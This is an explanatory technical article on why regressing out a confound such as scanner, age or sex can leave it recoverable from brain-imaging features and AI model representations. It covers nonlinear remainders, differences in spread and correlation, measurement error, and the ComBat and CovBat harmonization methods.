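# Why regressing out a known confound may leave it recoverable from neural representations

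## What is a confound, and what does regressing it out do?

Confound regression is a statistical method for removing the influence of an unwanted variable from measurements. The analyst fits a straight line that predicts each measurement from the variable, subtracts the prediction, and analyses the differences, called residuals. Brain-imaging researchers routinely use it to remove the effects of age, sex, head size or scanner before they look for signs of a disease or mental state. Concept erasure, which edits an AI model's internal numbers so that a chosen feature can no longer be predicted from them, uses closely related mathematics. In both fields the method equalises averages, but it can leave other traces of the variable.

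A study of Parkinson's disease shows the problem that the method is meant to solve. In *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, Souza, Winder and colleagues trained a neural network to tell patients from healthy people using 1,880 brain scans from 41 centres. They did not give the network the scanner model or centre for each scan during this training. It classified 74% of the test scans correctly. They then replaced the network's final layer and trained only the new layer to identify the scanner model, the centre or the person's sex. The new layer identified the right scanner model, out of 19, for 79% of the test scans, and the right centre for 71%.

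The share of patients also differed between centres and between scanners, so a network could predict Parkinson's well partly by recognising where a scan came from. Souza and colleagues estimated that about as much of the link between true and predicted diagnosis ran through the apparent site as through disease status alone. Such a classifier may do badly at a hospital that supplied none of the training scans.

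### Basic terms

A confound is a variable related to both the measurements and the outcome of interest, whose influence the analyst wants to exclude. In the Parkinson's database, scanner model is a confound because it affects the image and is correlated with the diagnosis. Sex is not a confound there, although the new layer could identify it with 75% accuracy. Men made up about 63% of both the patients and the healthy group, so knowing a person's sex did not help with the diagnosis.

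Whether a variable counts as a confound also depends on what the analyst wants to know. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, give the example of schizophrenia and substance abuse, which often occur together and are both associated with differences in grey matter. A researcher who predicts schizophrenia from scans will treat substance abuse as the confound, and a researcher who studies substance abuse will do the reverse. Someone who only wants accurate predictions may have no reason to remove either.

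*Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) defines a confound more narrowly, as a variable that affects the images and whose association with the outcome differs between the sample and the population where the model will be used. By this definition, age is not a confound if older people have dementia as often in the sample as they do in the clinic. The choice of definition affects when to apply a correction, but not how confound regression is calculated, because the calculation does not use the outcome.

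A representation is a list of numbers that describes one case, and each number is a feature. For a brain, the features might be the volumes of a few hundred regions or the activity at many thousands of points. For an AI model, they are the internal activations that an input produces. The Parkinson's study involves both kinds. The scan is a set of brain measurements, and the layer just before the network's output holds the network's representation of that scan.

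A probe is a classifier or regression trained to predict a variable from a representation. The replacement layer in the Parkinson's study is a linear probe, which multiplies each feature by a weight and bases its answer on the sum. With two features x₁ and x₂, it computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus a constant. A nonlinear probe can also use quantities such as x₁², the product x₁x₂, or a rule like "x₁ is far from zero in either direction". It can therefore recover a variable that a linear probe cannot, even from the same features.

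Probes with many adjustable weights can fit chance patterns in their training data, so researchers score them on held-out data, meaning cases used neither to fit the correction nor to train the probe. When data are scarce, they often use cross-validation. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, describe the usual form: the analyst splits the cases into equal parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been tested. Souza and colleagues set aside 402 scans for testing, but they also used the error on those scans to decide when to stop training, so the scans were not strictly held out and the accuracies may be slightly too high.

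Accuracy can mislead when one group is larger than another. Men supplied 262 of the 402 test scans, so a probe that always predicted "male" would be right 65% of the time, and the 75% accuracy for sex is only about 10 points better. The AUC avoids this problem because it is the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative cases score 0.6 and 0.1. The positive case scores higher in three of the four possible positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

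### Fitting the line and subtracting it

For one feature X and one confound C, the regression is

X = a + bC + residual.

The analyst chooses the intercept a and the slope b that minimize the sum of squared residuals. The slope is b = cov(C, X) / var(C), the covariance of the confound and the feature divided by the variance of the confound. The intercept then makes the line pass through the point where the confound and the feature both equal their means.

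In an invented example, four people aged 30, 40, 50 and 60 have a brain region that measures 11, 7, 8 and 4 units. The best-fitting line has intercept a = 16.5 and slope b = −0.2, a loss of 0.2 units per year of age. It predicts 10.5, 8.5, 6.5 and 4.5. Subtracting these predictions from the measurements leaves residuals of 0.5, −1.5, 1.5 and −0.5. The 50-year-old's residual of 1.5 means the region is 1.5 units larger than the line predicts at that age.

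These residuals have exactly zero correlation with age because of how the slope was chosen. The covariance between C and the residual is cov(C, X) − b·var(C), and substituting the formula for b makes it zero. Intuitively, if the residuals still tended to rise or fall with age, a line with a different slope would have fitted better.

The calculation becomes simpler when the confound has only two values. Let C be 0 for scanner A and 1 for scanner B. The line then predicts a for everyone scanned on A and a + b for everyone scanned on B. Nothing ties these two numbers together, so each settles at the value closest, in squared distance, to the measurements in its own group. That value is the group's mean. Regressing out a two-group confound is therefore the same as subtracting from each case the mean of its own group, as six more invented measurements show:

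| Person | Scanner | C | X | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| 5 | B | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 11 | 8 | 3 |

Before the correction, the scanner B group averaged 3 units more than the scanner A group. Afterwards, both groups average zero. With 41 sites, the analyst needs a separate zero-or-one column for every site but one, and the regression again subtracts each site's mean from that site's data.

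A real representation has many features, and the regression fits a separate line to each. Rao and colleagues write the operation as G − Ĉ(ĈᵀĈ)⁻¹ĈᵀG, where G has a row for each person and a column for each feature, and Ĉ contains the confounds and a column of ones for the intercept. The formula gives the same result as fitting the columns of G one at a time, so no feature's correction takes account of any other feature.

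The guarantee still extends to combinations of features. If every residual has zero covariance with the confound, so does any weighted sum of residuals, because its covariance with the confound is the same weighted sum of the individual covariances. A linear regression predicting the confound from all the residuals together can therefore do no better than guessing the confound's mean, at least on the data used to fit the original regressions.

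### Why analysts prefer regression to discarding cases

Researchers can also deal with a confound by choosing which cases to compare. *Confound modelling in UK Biobank brain imaging* (Alfaro-Almagro, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) lists several ways to do this. Restriction means admitting only people who are alike on the confound, such as men of one age and nationality. Matching means selecting patients and healthy people so that the two groups have similar values of the confound. Stratification means dividing the data into levels of the confound.

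Matching can discard a lot of data. Men have on average about 15% more space inside the skull than women, so a study that matches the sexes on brain size must favour men with small brains and women with large ones. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* (More, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2021) objects that such a sample represents the extremes of the population. Rao and colleagues add that matching becomes harder as the number of confounds grows, or when the outcome is a continuous score rather than two groups. Dropping cases can also distort the result. When Snoek and colleagues discarded cases until confound and outcome were no longer correlated, classifiers did better than they should have, because the selection tended to remove the people who were hardest to classify.

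Another option is to keep every case and give the confound to the classifier as an extra input. Rao and colleagues tried this in two prediction problems, and the models were less accurate than ones that ignored the confound. Regressing out the confound was no more accurate than ignoring it either. Researchers use regression mainly to help interpret the results. A researcher who has regressed out brain size hopes to conclude that whatever still predicts sex is something else about the brain.

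The difference can be large. In *Reliability and predictability of phenotype information from functional connectivity*, predictions of physical strength from brain connectivity correlated at 0.6 with the measured values. Regressing age and sex out of the strength scores lowered the correlation to 0.1. The study corrected the outcome, not the brain features, but the arithmetic is the same.

Regression also keeps every scan, handles many confounds at once, and produces a table of the same shape as the original, so any later analysis can use it. These conveniences help explain its wide use. *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions* (Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues, 2020) describes regressing confounds out of each input variable as the most common method of control in the field.

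### Confound modelling in UK Biobank

An elaborate version of the practice comes from UK Biobank, a British health study that had released brain scans from more than 40,000 people by early 2020. At that scale, even a very small confounding effect can produce a statistically significant false finding. Alfaro-Almagro and colleagues assembled 602 confound variables and tested them on 3,913 brain measures from 39,694 people. They started with 80 basic variables, including age, sex, head size, head motion and the position of the scanner table, and expanded these to 240 by letting the effects differ between imaging sites.

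They then allowed for nonlinear effects. For each quantitative confound, they tried its square, a version transformed to follow a bell curve, and the square of that version, and they kept the 158 of these 549 candidates that explained the most variance. They also added 84 products of pairs of confounds, for cases where one confound changes the effect of another, and 120 variables that track slow drifts with the date and time of the scan. The nonlinear terms explained little of the variance on average, but there were sizeable exceptions. For example, a transformed version of table position explained 4.4% of the variance in one brain measure beyond what the basic confounds explained.

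All 602 variables together explained 11.1% of the variance in an average brain measure, compared with 4.4% for a conventional set of 29. Most of that gap is not due to the larger number of variables, since 602 columns of random numbers would explain only about 1.5% in a sample of this size. This suggests that the conventional set leaves a good deal of confound-related variation in the data. Large sets are still used. *The role of age in the relationship between brain structure and cognition*, a 2026 UK Biobank analysis, started with 562 imaging confounds, kept 17 unchanged, reduced the other 545 to a smaller number of components, and used linear regression to remove both the 17 confounds and the components.

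A regression that includes squares and products of the confounds still estimates an average for each value of the confounds and subtracts it, but that average can now follow a curve. Squaring a two-group confound coded as 0 and 1 adds nothing, since 0² is 0 and 1² is 1.

Alfaro-Almagro and colleagues also examined an effect that no such term can capture, in which the confound multiplies the true brain measure rather than just adding to it. For the eight confounds they tested, this effect was generally slightly smaller than the curved one and larger than a random variable would produce.

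### What the subtraction leaves open

In some datasets, the correction appears to work completely. In *High-dimensional detection of imaging response to treatment in multiple sclerosis*, a classifier could identify the scanner's manufacturer from the imaging measures with an AUC of 0.77 before confound regression and 0.50 afterwards. For the scanner's magnet strength, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.50. But Dinga and colleagues concluded from real and simulated data that machine learning models can pick up confound information that remains after the confound is regressed out of each input variable.

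The two results are compatible because the regression guarantees only that the residuals have no linear correlation with the confound. Chyzhyk and colleagues note that the linear model deals with covariances and ignores more complex dependencies. The scanner table above contains such a dependency. Both groups' residuals average zero, so the correlation between residual and scanner is zero, but a residual of 3 or −3 can only have come from scanner B.

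Two kinds of information in the residuals could still predict the confound, even when it has zero linear correlation with every feature and every weighted sum of features. Leftover information was in the representation before the correction and survives it. Injected information comes from the correction itself.

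## What can remain after the fitted line is subtracted?

Confound regression leaves residuals that have zero correlation with the confound. Most of the information about the confound that remains is there because the residuals fail one of two stronger conditions.

### Zero correlation, equal means and independence

Let R be a residual and C the confound. They have zero correlation if cov(C, R) = 0, which means the best straight line for predicting either from the other is flat. R has equal conditional means if its average is the same at every value of C. If C is age, people aged 30, 50 and 70 must all have the same average residual. R and C are independent if the entire distribution of R, including its spread and shape, is the same at every value of C. Only independence prevents every possible probe from recovering C, because R then contains no information about C. When there are several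 features, their joint distribution, including the correlations between them, must be the same at every value of C.

Independence implies equal conditional means, and equal conditional means imply zero correlation, but neither implication holds in reverse. The first holds because identical distributions have the same mean. For the second, the covariance is the average of (C − mean of C) × R. If R averages m at every value of C, this equals m times the average of (C − mean of C), which is zero.

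For a categorical confound, such as scanner or site, regression subtracts each category's mean from the features, so all categories end up with the same mean and the features are uncorrelated with the confound. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from language models, proves that these two conditions are equivalent when each category has its own zero-or-one column. This is because the covariance between a feature and such a column is the category's share of the cases times the gap between the category's mean and the overall mean.

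What remains depends partly on how the confound is coded. Suppose an analyst numbers three equally large sites 1, 2 and 3 in a single column, and a feature averages 0, 3 and 0 at those sites. The best-fitting line is flat at 1, so the residuals average −1, 2 and −1. They have zero correlation with the site number but still distinguish site 2 from the other two. The same problem can occur with a continuous confound such as age, because a straight line may not match the feature's average at every age.

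If the confound and all the features jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution, the residuals contain no information about the confound, because zero correlation then implies independence. It is not enough for each variable to be normally distributed on its own. For example, suppose a confound is normally distributed around zero, and a feature is made by flipping the confound's sign for each person on the toss of a coin. The feature is also normally distributed and has zero correlation with the confound, but its absolute value equals the confound's for everyone. The common preprocessing step of transforming each feature to a normal distribution therefore doesn't guarantee that regression will remove all information about the confound. Alfaro-Almagro and colleagues applied this step to every brain measure in their UK Biobank study, which limits the influence of outliers but does not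 make the joint distribution normal.

### A curved relation

Let a be age, rescaled so that −1 means 20 years, 0 means 50 and 1 means 80, with people spread evenly over the range. Suppose that a feature depends on age as

X = a + a².

Over this range, a averages 0, a² averages 1/3 and a³ averages 0. The covariance of a and X is the average of a² + a³, which is 1/3. The variance of a is also 1/3, so the fitted slope is 1. The intercept is the mean of X, again 1/3. Subtracting the line leaves

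residual = a + a² − (1/3 + a) = a² − 1/3.

The residual has zero correlation with age because a³ averages zero, but its mean still varies with age. The residual is −1/3 for everyone aged 50 and 2/3 for everyone aged 20 or 80. Adding 1/3 and taking the square root recovers |a| exactly. For instance, a residual of 0.307 gives |a| = 0.8, so the person is either 26 or 74.

A flexible probe can still miss the remaining information about age if the analyst trains it on the wrong target. Since ages 26 and 74 are equally likely, predicting 50 minimizes the expected squared error, and the same is true for every other residual. A neural network trained to predict age with squared error would therefore learn to predict 50 for everyone. The analyst might conclude that the data no longer contained information about age, although a probe trained to separate people near 50 from people far from 50 would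 make no mistakes.

Nonlinear effects in real brain data are much smaller. In UK Biobank, Alfaro-Almagro and colleagues found that a nonlinear version of age added at most 2.25% to the variance explained in any brain measure, and no nonlinear term added more than 0.14% on average.

Small remainders in individual features can add up when a probe combines them. Suppose the same curve accounts for 1% of the variance in each of 100 features, and the other 99% is independent across features. If a probe sums the features, the curve becomes 100 times larger and its variance 10,000 times larger, while the variance of everything else grows only 100 times, so the curve accounts for about half the variance of the sum. Brain measures are correlated with one another, so the gain will usually be smaller in practice.

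### A difference in spread

In the previous section's scanner table, the residuals were three times as widely spread on scanner B as on scanner A. A more realistic version has many people, split equally between the two scanners. The residuals on each scanner are normally distributed with a mean of zero, but the standard deviation is 1 for scanner A and 3 for scanner B, so the variances are 1 and 9.

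The best guess is the scanner that more often produces a residual of the observed size. The density at x is proportional to exp(−x²/2) for scanner A and to (1/3)exp(−x²/18) for scanner B. Setting these equal gives x² = (9/4) ln 3 ≈ 2.47, or |x| ≈ 1.57. A residual is more likely to come from scanner A if |x| is below this threshold and from scanner B if it is above. This rule is right for 88% of the people on scanner A and 60% of those on scanner B, or 74% overall. A probe that scores each person by |x| has an AUC of 0.80, whereas scoring by x gives exactly 0.5.

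Brain measures often differ in spread between the sexes. *Greater male than female variability in regional brain structure across the lifespan* (Wierenga, Doucet and colleagues, 2020) pooled scans from 16,683 healthy people aged 1 to 90. It compared the variance of each brain measure in males and females after adjusting for age, cohort and scanning conditions. All 14 subcortical volumes varied more in males, with 13% to 43% more variance (log variance ratios of 0.12 to 0.36). Regressing out sex would not alter these figures, because subtracting the same number from everyone in a group does not change the group's variance.

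Cortical thickness varied more in males in 41 of 68 regions, and in 37 of those 41 the male average was not significantly larger. This is evidence against the idea that males vary more only because their brains are larger on average.

Other samples agree on volume but less well on thickness. In *Sex Differences in the Adult Human Brain*, with 5,216 UK Biobank participants, the variance of regional volumes differed significantly between the sexes in 64 of 68 regions, with female-to-male ratios of 0.67 to 0.88. The variance of thickness differed in only one region, where women varied more. Wierenga and colleagues may have detected more differences in thickness variability because their sample was larger, as the differences they found were small, with a log ratio of 0.11 at most. *More similarity than difference*, a study of children aged 9 to 11, also found unequal variances. Adjusting for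 covariates such as total brain volume made the sex differences in regional measures negligible, but it increased the number of white-matter regions where variances differed significantly between the sexes.

With normal distributions and equal means, a variance ratio of 1.43 lets a probe predict a person's sex from one region with only about 54% accuracy. If 68 independent regions all had that ratio, a probe that added up their squared residuals would be about 85% accurate. As with curves, correlation between regions will usually reduce this accuracy.

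### A difference in correlation

Now suppose that each person has two features, x₁ and x₂, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 on both scanners. Their correlation is +0.8 on scanner A and −0.8 on scanner B. Each feature alone has the same distribution on both scanners, so even an unlimited nonlinear probe given only one feature could not identify the scanner better than chance.

The two features together carry information about the scanner because their signs usually match on scanner A and usually differ on scanner B. For normal variables with correlation r, the probability of matching signs is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is 0.795 when r = 0.8. Guessing scanner A when x₁x₂ is positive and scanner B otherwise is therefore right about 80% of the time, and no other rule does better when the groups are equally large.

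This is a difference in spread along a diagonal. The sum x₁ + x₂ has variance 1 + 1 + 2r, which is 3.6 on scanner A and 0.4 on scanner B, a ratio of nine. An analyst would see the difference by plotting the spread of the sum, but not by plotting the spread of each feature separately.

Correlations between brain regions can differ between groups in this way. Wierenga and colleagues cite an earlier study of children and adolescents in which the volumes of several brain regions were more closely correlated with each other in males than in females. Before looking for the same pattern in their own data, they gave every region the same mean and standard deviation in both sexes, so that only the correlations could differ.

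### Moments and polynomial probes

In general, which probes fail depends on which moments the groups share. A moment is the average of a product of one or more features. First-order moments are the means of single features. Second-order moments are the averages of squares such as x₁² and of products such as x₁x₂. Third-order moments are the averages of products of three features, in which the same feature may appear more than once.

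A polynomial probe of degree N is a weighted sum of such products with up to N factors each, plus a constant. With N = 1 it is a linear probe, and with N = 2 it can also use squares and pairwise products. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) proves that if every moment up to order N is the same in all groups, no polynomial probe of degree N has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The result holds for any convex loss, including squared error and the logistic loss commonly used to train classifiers. The probe's average output within a group depends only on those moments, so if they match, the average is the same in every group. Under a convex loss, variation around that average cannot lower the expected loss.

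They also prove the converse for a class of losses that includes cross-entropy, of which the logistic loss is the two-group version. If the best probe of degree N is a constant, the moments up to order N must match. An analyst who knows the lowest order at which the groups differ therefore knows the simplest polynomial probe that can tell them apart:

| Difference between scanners | Moments that match | Lowest moment that differs (A, B) | Degree of probe needed |
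|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Means | Average of x²: 1, 9 | 2 |
| Correlation | Means and variances | Average of x₁x₂: 0.8, −0.8 | 2 |
| Skew | Means and variances | Average of x³: 72, −72 | 3 |

The skew row describes a new case, in which nine in ten people on scanner A have a residual of −1 and the tenth has a residual of 9. On scanner B the signs are reversed, so nine in ten have 1 and the tenth has −9. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 9, but their third moments differ.

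This case also shows that "no better than a constant guess" refers here only to a convex loss. Labeling every positive residual "scanner B" is right for 90% of people and needs only a cut-off on the original feature. The theorem still holds, because a convex loss penalizes a probe more heavily the further its score is on the wrong side. One residual nine times as large in the wrong direction cancels nine small ones in the right direction, so training drives the weight on the feature to zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the AUC, which depends on ranking rather than on a convex loss. Equal group means do not force every linear score to an AUC of 0.5. In the skew case, ranking people by the raw residual gives an AUC of 0.81. But a linear probe fitted fully with the logistic loss would give everyone in the fitting data the same score, and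 so have an AUC of 0.5 on that data.

The number of distinct moments grows quickly with their order, from 68 means for 68 brain regions to 2,346 second-order moments and 54,740 third-order ones. Regressing out a two-group confound equalises the means. For measurements with a limited range, matching the moments of every order would make the groups' distributions identical, but no finite sample is large enough to estimate them all. Methods that go beyond the means usually start with the second order. Quirke and Belrose built an eraser that equalises means and covariances. One version of *MANCE* (2026), another concept-erasure method, removes the differences in group means and then projects out the directions in which the groups' covariances differ most.

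### Adding squares and products to the regression

The obvious repair is to add squares and products of the confounds to the regression, as the UK Biobank study did.

Regressing X = a + a² on both a and a² removes the age curve. The fit is perfect, so the residual is zero for everyone. In real data, the residual would still contain unrelated variation, but its average would no longer change with age.

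The added terms must match the shape of the curve. If the feature were a⁴ instead, a regression on a and a² would leave residuals of about 0.09 at age 50, −0.10 near ages 30 and 70, and 0.23 at ages 20 and 80. More terms or a more flexible type of regression can shrink these errors. With enough data, such a regression can make the average residual nearly the same at every value of the confound. It cannot remove any other dependence on the confound, because it estimates only the feature's average at each value.

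Regression therefore cannot remove the scanner differences in the spread and correlation cases. Each feature already averages zero on both scanners, so the best prediction is zero for everyone and subtracting it changes nothing, with or without the extra terms.

The failure is not peculiar to confounds with two values. The multiplying effect that Alfaro-Almagro and colleagues tested in UK Biobank produces a difference in spread for a continuous confound. In their model, the recorded measure is

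J = I + aA + bA² + cAI,

where I is the true brain measure, A is the confound, and a, b and c are constants. Take I as a deviation from its own mean, independent of A. A regression on A and A² removes the two middle terms and leaves I + cAI, or (1 + cA)I. This averages zero at every value of A, but its spread changes with A. If c is 0.2, the true measure appears multiplied by 1.2 in people one standard deviation above average on the confound and by 0.8 in people one standard deviation below. The variance is then 2.25 times as large in the first set of people as in the second.

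To remove a difference in spread, the analyst has to rescale the residuals, for example by dividing each scanner's residuals by their standard deviation. Rescaling would not change the correlation case, where both features already have a standard deviation of 1 on both scanners. Adding the product x₁x₂ as an extra column and regressing the scanner out of it would not help either, because a probe can still compute the product from the original two columns. Only a correction that changes x₁ and x₂ together can remove a difference in their correlation.

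### Errors in the recorded confound

The recorded confound is often only an estimate, and regressing it out then leaves some of the true confound behind, even if every relationship is linear. Perrett and Kanopka (2026), in *Measurement Induced Confounding*, describe error-free measurement as an often overlooked assumption of studies that adjust for confounds. Age and scanner model are usually recorded accurately, but head motion is harder to measure. For structural scans, UK Biobank estimates it with a model trained on 871 hand-rated scans to predict how a human rater would have scored the motion.

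*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, by Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream and swimming-pool deaths. Both rise on hot days, but neither affects the other. Over 120 simulated days, their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot they felt reduced it only to 0.33. The ratings had a reliability of 0.4, so true differences in temperature accounted for 40% of their variance and error for the rest. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the correlation remained statistically significant 92% of the time after controlling for the ratings.

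The same thing happens to the features in a representation. Let T be the true confound, with variance 1, and let the recorded version be C = T + e, where e is an independent error with variance 1.5. The reliability is 1/2.5 = 0.4. A feature is X = T + n, where n is unrelated variation with variance 1. Regressing X on T would give a slope of 1 and remove T completely. Regressing X on C gives a slope of cov(C, X)/var(C) = 1/2.5 = 0.4, because the error dilutes the relationship. The residual is

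X − 0.4C = 0.6T − 0.4e + n.

The residual has exactly zero correlation with the recorded confound, but if the recording's reliability is 0.4, its correlation with the true confound, T, is still 0.47, down from 0.71 before the correction. With a reliability of 0.8, it would be 0.18. More features make the problem worse if each contains T plus its own independent variation. Averaging many of their residuals cancels that variation, and at a reliability of 0.4 the correlation with T rises towards 0.77.

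A linear probe could detect this trace, unlike those left by curves and spreads, but only if the analyst had the true confound to train it on. If T, e and n are all normally distributed, the residual is independent of the recorded confound C, so no probe, however flexible, can predict C from it.

Large samples do not solve the problem, because more data make the test better at detecting all associations, including those due to the part of the confound that the correction failed to remove. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a test with an intended error rate of 5% would wrongly report that a predictor matters beyond the confound. When both variables had a reliability of 0.4, the rate was 20% for a sample of 120 with correlations of 0.5, and 76% for a sample of 30,000, despite weaker correlations of 0.2. Even at a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists conventionally accept, the rate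 for the larger sample was 25%.

To correct for measurement error, Westfall and Yarkoni propose structural equation modelling, which treats the true confound as an unobserved variable and estimates how much error each measurement of it contains. Alfaro-Almagro and colleagues object that this requires several measurements of the same confound, which UK Biobank generally lacks. They accept that their regressions may underestimate the confounds' effects. However, Westfall and Yarkoni also describe a version for a single measurement, in which the analyst assumes a value for its reliability, repeats the analysis over a range of plausible values and checks whether the conclusion changes.

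## Can scanner differences still be read from brain scans after correction?

Scanner differences can often still be read from brain scans, even after corrections that do more than subtract each scanner's mean. Researchers who pool scans from several hospitals often harmonize them first, meaning they statistically correct for differences between scanners or sites. ComBat, a widely used method, equalizes the mean and spread of each measurement. CovBat extends ComBat by also trying to equalize the correlations between measurements. Several research groups have trained classifiers on the corrected data to find out how much scanner information each method leaves.

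### How ComBat works

Statisticians devised ComBat to combine batches of gene-expression data, and brain-imaging researchers later adopted it. It had more than 8,000 citations by March 2025, according to Jodoin, Edde and colleagues (2025), in *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI*. For one brain measurement y, the model is

y = α + xβ + γ + δe.

Here α is an intercept, x contains the characteristics whose effects the researcher wants to keep, such as age, sex and diagnosis, and β gives the sizes of those effects. The site adds a constant γ to the measurement and multiplies the remaining person-to-person variation, e, by δ.

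ComBat first estimates α and β by regression and subtracts their contribution. It then measures the mean and spread of what remains at each site. Finally, it removes the site's shift, divides by the site's spread factor, and restores the effects of age, sex and diagnosis:

corrected y = (y − α − xβ − γ)/δ + α + xβ.

Dividing by δ removes the difference in spread that ordinary confound regression leaves behind.

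A site with only a few people gives unreliable estimates of γ and δ, so ComBat borrows strength across measurements. It assumes that a site's shifts in its various measurements, once standardized, come from a single bell curve, and it pulls each estimated shift towards the site's average shift. The site's own estimate for a measurement gets the weight

nτ² / (nτ² + δ²),

where n is the number of people at the site and τ² is the variance of the site's shifts across measurements. If τ² is 0.25 and δ² is 1, the weight is 0.5 for a site with four people and 0.96 for a site with 100. ComBat treats the spread factors similarly. This makes the estimates more stable, but it also means that part of a small site's measured shift stays in the data. Jodoin and colleagues add that a poor starting assumption about the spread can distort the correction even at sites with more than 100 people.

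They also criticise ComBat's assumption that age and other characteristics have the same effect at every site. If a scanner inflates every measurement by 20%, it also inflates the yearly loss of tissue by 20%. ComBat subtracts the same age slope at every site, so the corrected measurements from that scanner still fall too steeply with age.

Even when all these assumptions hold, ComBat cannot remove a difference in correlation, because it shifts and rescales each measurement separately.

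### Detecting a Siemens scanner

In *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data*, Chen, Beer and colleagues (2021) tested whether a classifier could still recognise scanners after ComBat. They used the first phase of the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), in which scanners varied more than in later phases. They assigned two people to the same site only if their scans matched in location, manufacturer, scanner model, head coil and magnet strength. Dropping sites with fewer than three people left 505 people at 64 sites. Siemens made the scanners used for 213 people, General Electric for 222 and Philips for 70. Each person had 62 thickness measurements of the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

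Chen and colleagues used a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, each built from a series of cut-offs on the measurements. They first regressed age, sex and diagnosis out of the measurements so that the forest could not use differences in who was scanned where. They then trained it on a random half of the people to tell Siemens scans from all other scans, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 100 times.

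The median AUC fell from 0.89 on the uncorrected data to 0.66 after ComBat. ComBat removed most, but not all, of the forest's advantage over chance.

The remaining scanner differences may have been in means as well as in correlations. The sites averaged only about eight people each, so ComBat's borrowing across measurements may have left some differences in the means. A multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA), which tests whether groups differ in their means on many measurements at once, still showed a significant difference between manufacturers after ComBat (p < 0.001). But unequal covariances can also affect this test, so the result does not establish which kind of difference remained.

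### How CovBat aligns correlations

CovBat calculates the principal components of the ComBat residuals across all sites, before adding back the effects of age, sex and diagnosis. The first component is the weighted sum of the residuals that varies most between people, with the squared weights adding up to one. Each later component varies as much as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A person's score on a component is the value of that sum for that person.

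CovBat then shifts and rescales each site's scores on the leading components so that their means and variances match those of the whole sample. It converts the scores back into the original measurements and adds back the effects of age, sex and diagnosis. Chen and colleagues adjusted 37 components, which accounted for 95% of the variance.

An invented example shows why rescaling the scores changes correlations. Suppose that two brain regions have a variance of 1 on both scanners, but their correlation is 0.8 on scanner A and 0.2 on scanner B. With equal numbers of people on each, the correlation in the pooled data is 0.5. The two principal components are the sum and the difference of the regions, each divided by √2:

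| Variance of the component | Scanner A | Scanner B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

CovBat rescales the scores so that their variances are 1.5 and 0.5 on both scanners. When it converts the scores back, each region again has a variance of 1, and the correlation is 0.5 on both scanners.

After CovBat, the random forest's median AUC for detecting a Siemens scanner fell to 0.46, and MANOVA no longer detected a difference between manufacturers (p = 1). An AUC can fall below 0.5 when the correction was fitted on data that included the test cases, for reasons given in a later section. Chen and colleagues got largely the same results when they fitted CovBat on only a subset of the people.

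They also compared the covariance matrices of the three largest sites. Site A had 23 people on a Siemens scanner, and sites B and C each had 20 people on the same model of General Electric scanner. The distance between two matrices is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries:

| Sites compared | Uncorrected | ComBat | CovBat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5.39 | 4.29 | 2.60 |
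| A and C | 5.82 | 4.27 | 2.50 |
| B and C | 4.69 | 3.32 | 2.67 |

Before correction, most pairs of regions covaried more strongly at site A than at the other two sites, and matching regions in the left and right hemispheres were less closely correlated at site C. These patterns looked much the same after ComBat but were much weaker after CovBat. However, a covariance matrix for 62 regions has 1,953 distinct entries, and 20 people are too few to estimate them precisely. Some of the difference between the sites' matrices must be due to chance, which may be why two sites with the same scanner model differed almost as much as sites with different models.

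### When only the correlations differ

A simulation gives clearer evidence that correlations alone can reveal a site. Chen and colleagues generated 62 thickness values for 250 people at each of three sites, and gave a quarter of the people a simulated diagnosis. Site and diagnosis affected only the covariances between measurements, not their means or variances. To make the sites' covariance patterns complex and unrelated, the researchers shrank three different images to 62 by 62 pixels and used the pixel values as the site effects.

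A random forest could identify people from the first site with a high AUC. ComBat made almost no difference because it corrects means and variances, which already matched across sites. CovBat lowered the AUC substantially, but not to chance.

The forest could also detect the simulated diagnosis from the correlations, and detected it better after CovBat. Correlations can therefore carry information that a researcher wants to keep, so deleting all of them would be a poor way to hide the scanner.

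In the real data, the corrections did not weaken predictions of disease or sex. The median AUC for telling people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people was 0.74 before correction, 0.78 after ComBat and 0.79 after CovBat. For sex, it was 0.66, 0.69 and 0.70. The differences between ComBat and CovBat were not statistically significant. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because both methods used everyone's sex and diagnosis during correction, including those of people in the test half. If a researcher leaves a characteristic out of the model, either method may remove its effects along with the site's.

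### Where CovBat falls short

CovBat changes the variances of the component scores at each site, but it takes the components themselves from the pooled data. It works well if the sites differ mainly in how much people vary along those components. In a simulation where they did, it reduced the distances between the sites' covariance matrices by 73% to 85%. When Chen and colleagues simulated image-based site effects instead, along with differences in mean and variance, the reduction was only 12% to 19%. For one pair of sites, CovBat did no better than ComBat.

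In the previous section's extreme example, two features are correlated at +0.8 on one scanner and −0.8 on the other. If each scanner was used for the same number of people, these correlations cancel out in the pooled data. The components can then be the two original features, which already have the same variance on both scanners, so CovBat would change nothing.

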